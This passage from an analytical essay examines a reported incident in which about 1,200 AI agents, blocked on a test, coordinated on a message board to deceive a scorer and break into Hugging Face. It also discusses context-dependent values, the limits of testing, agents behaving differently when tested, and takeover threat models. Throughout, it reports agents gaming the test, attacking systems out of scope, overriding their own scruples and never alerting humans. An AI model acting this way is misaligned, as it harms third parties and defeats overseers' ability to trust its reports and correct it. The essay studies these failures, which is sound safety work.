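| Helping other agents | 21 |

These agents were clearly goal-directed. When the permitted route was blocked, they found others, and when those seemed blocked too, they started research projects. A collection of shallow reflexes would not have done this. Many of them also sought credentials and infrastructure for general use, as we would expect from premise 3, even though their goal was only to pass a test.

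The agents fit the picture of a maximizer less well. An agent that maximized its own score would not have risked it for others, but several agents ran experiments likely to end their own runs so that the group could learn from the results. Some reasoned that they had little left to lose. Others were reluctant, and one tried to delay its experiment by two hours before another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Agents also shared tools that didn't help with their own tasks.

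Maximizing the whole group's score would explain the agents' sacrifices, but it doesn't easily explain their scruples. One agent wanted to email a researcher from a hacked account to ask for data access. It asked the others for permission, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, so it gave up. Meanwhile the attack on Hugging Face continued. It is hard to see how a single set of tradeoffs would forbid the email but allow a large break-in. Most of the time, the agents overrode their scruples. One conceded that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

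This is closer to shard theory, in which several influences bear on one decision and the context affects which one prevails. The agents' sociable behavior may have a similar explanation. A researcher remarked that their training had sometimes required them to collaborate, so they may have carried a useful habit into a setting where it did harm. Their interest in Hugging Face also seems to have depended on the task. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in the attack when it found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had a reason to keep the access.

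The evidence about motives has serious limits. An agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack and made several mistakes in the analysis. They couldn't run the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. They also didn't investigate how training produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

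### Why good conduct in tests is weak evidence

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what you want during training wouldn't necessarily do anything like what you want if it became more capable. People often take this to be a worry about hidden goals. Context-dependence is another reason for the same worry, because a system can behave well in every test without hiding anything and still behave badly in contexts nobody has tested.

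If a system had one utility function and acted on it openly, we could use tests in one setting to predict its behavior in others. Someone who had seen how it traded safety against speed in a warehouse could predict how it would make that tradeoff in a hospital. If its values depend on context, we may learn hardly anything about how it would behave in the hospital by watching it in the warehouse.

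Testing works well only when the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Suppose a system goes wrong once in 1,000 uses, at random. The chance that it passes 3,000 tests is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so a clean record on 3,000 tests is decent evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 1,000. Even a rate below that could mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. But if the system goes wrong only in a situation that none of the tests includes, 3,000 more tests of the same kind won't help. For example, testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal what 1,200 of them would do with a message board.

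A test is itself a context, and Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently when it said it was being tested. More realistic tests help with this, but they don't cover situations that nobody has thought of, including those that capable agents create for themselves.

### Does a local trigger keep the harm local?

Context-dependence also gives some reason for optimism. To take control from people, a system would probably have to do many different things over a long time, such as gathering resources, hiding its actions and waiting for the right moment. A motive activated in one situation may be inactive in the next, where other motives might work against it. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the harmful motive has an independent 90% chance of being active at each one. The chance that it is active at all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

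This is a strong reply to the idea that one bad response in a test reveals a secret plan to take over. It is weaker for agents that keep notes, because their steps are not independent. An agent that writes down what it is doing and reads the notes before its next step restores the context that started the behavior. The plan is in the notes, just as the plan for reassembling a freewheel is in the row of parts on the ground.

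Something like this happened in July. The agent that set up the main message board had decided that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent started on the same task with far more time to run, and the first agent passed on its findings and unfinished projects. The second agent then coordinated much of the cheating. The aim outlasted the first agent, even though neither agent needed a lasting goal beyond its own task.

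The campaign weakened on July 12, when many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. So the harm was limited partly by how long the agents ran, not just by their changing motives.

Copies of one model are another difficulty for the optimistic reply. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the chances are independent, about ten will misbehave each day. If all the copies respond to the same trigger, which appears on one day in 100, all 1,000 will misbehave on that day and none will on the others. The average is the same, but people can deal with ten at a time much more easily than 1,000.

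### Many limited agents, one plan

Nobody planned the order in Chapman's stack of bowls, but the agents on the message board did plan. The main coordinator considered several ways to deceive the scorer and assigned agents to work on each, and they reported what they found. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through others. Agents specialized, recruited volunteers for risky experiments, and developed signals for telling each other to wait or stop.

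The group could therefore represent courses of action, compare them and carry one out over several days. The researchers judged that it reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a very long run. This matters for premise 5 because a group may be able to do what none of its members can.

The group was still far from a maximizer. Its members duplicated work, got into conflicts, and confidently announced patterns in their data that weren't there. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist in the form they imagined. Human organizations have similar faults and can still do a great deal of damage.

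Drexler recommends building systems out of many limited parts, some of which propose plans while others evaluate them, carry out narrow tasks or check the results. The message board had all of these functions, but it lacked people choosing among the plans, which Drexler considers essential. The agents treated the board as the authority, and some reported their security concerns to it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and no agent did so.

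A group can also do harm that one agent, acting alone, would have refused to do. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but it could not stop the roughly 700 others that took part.
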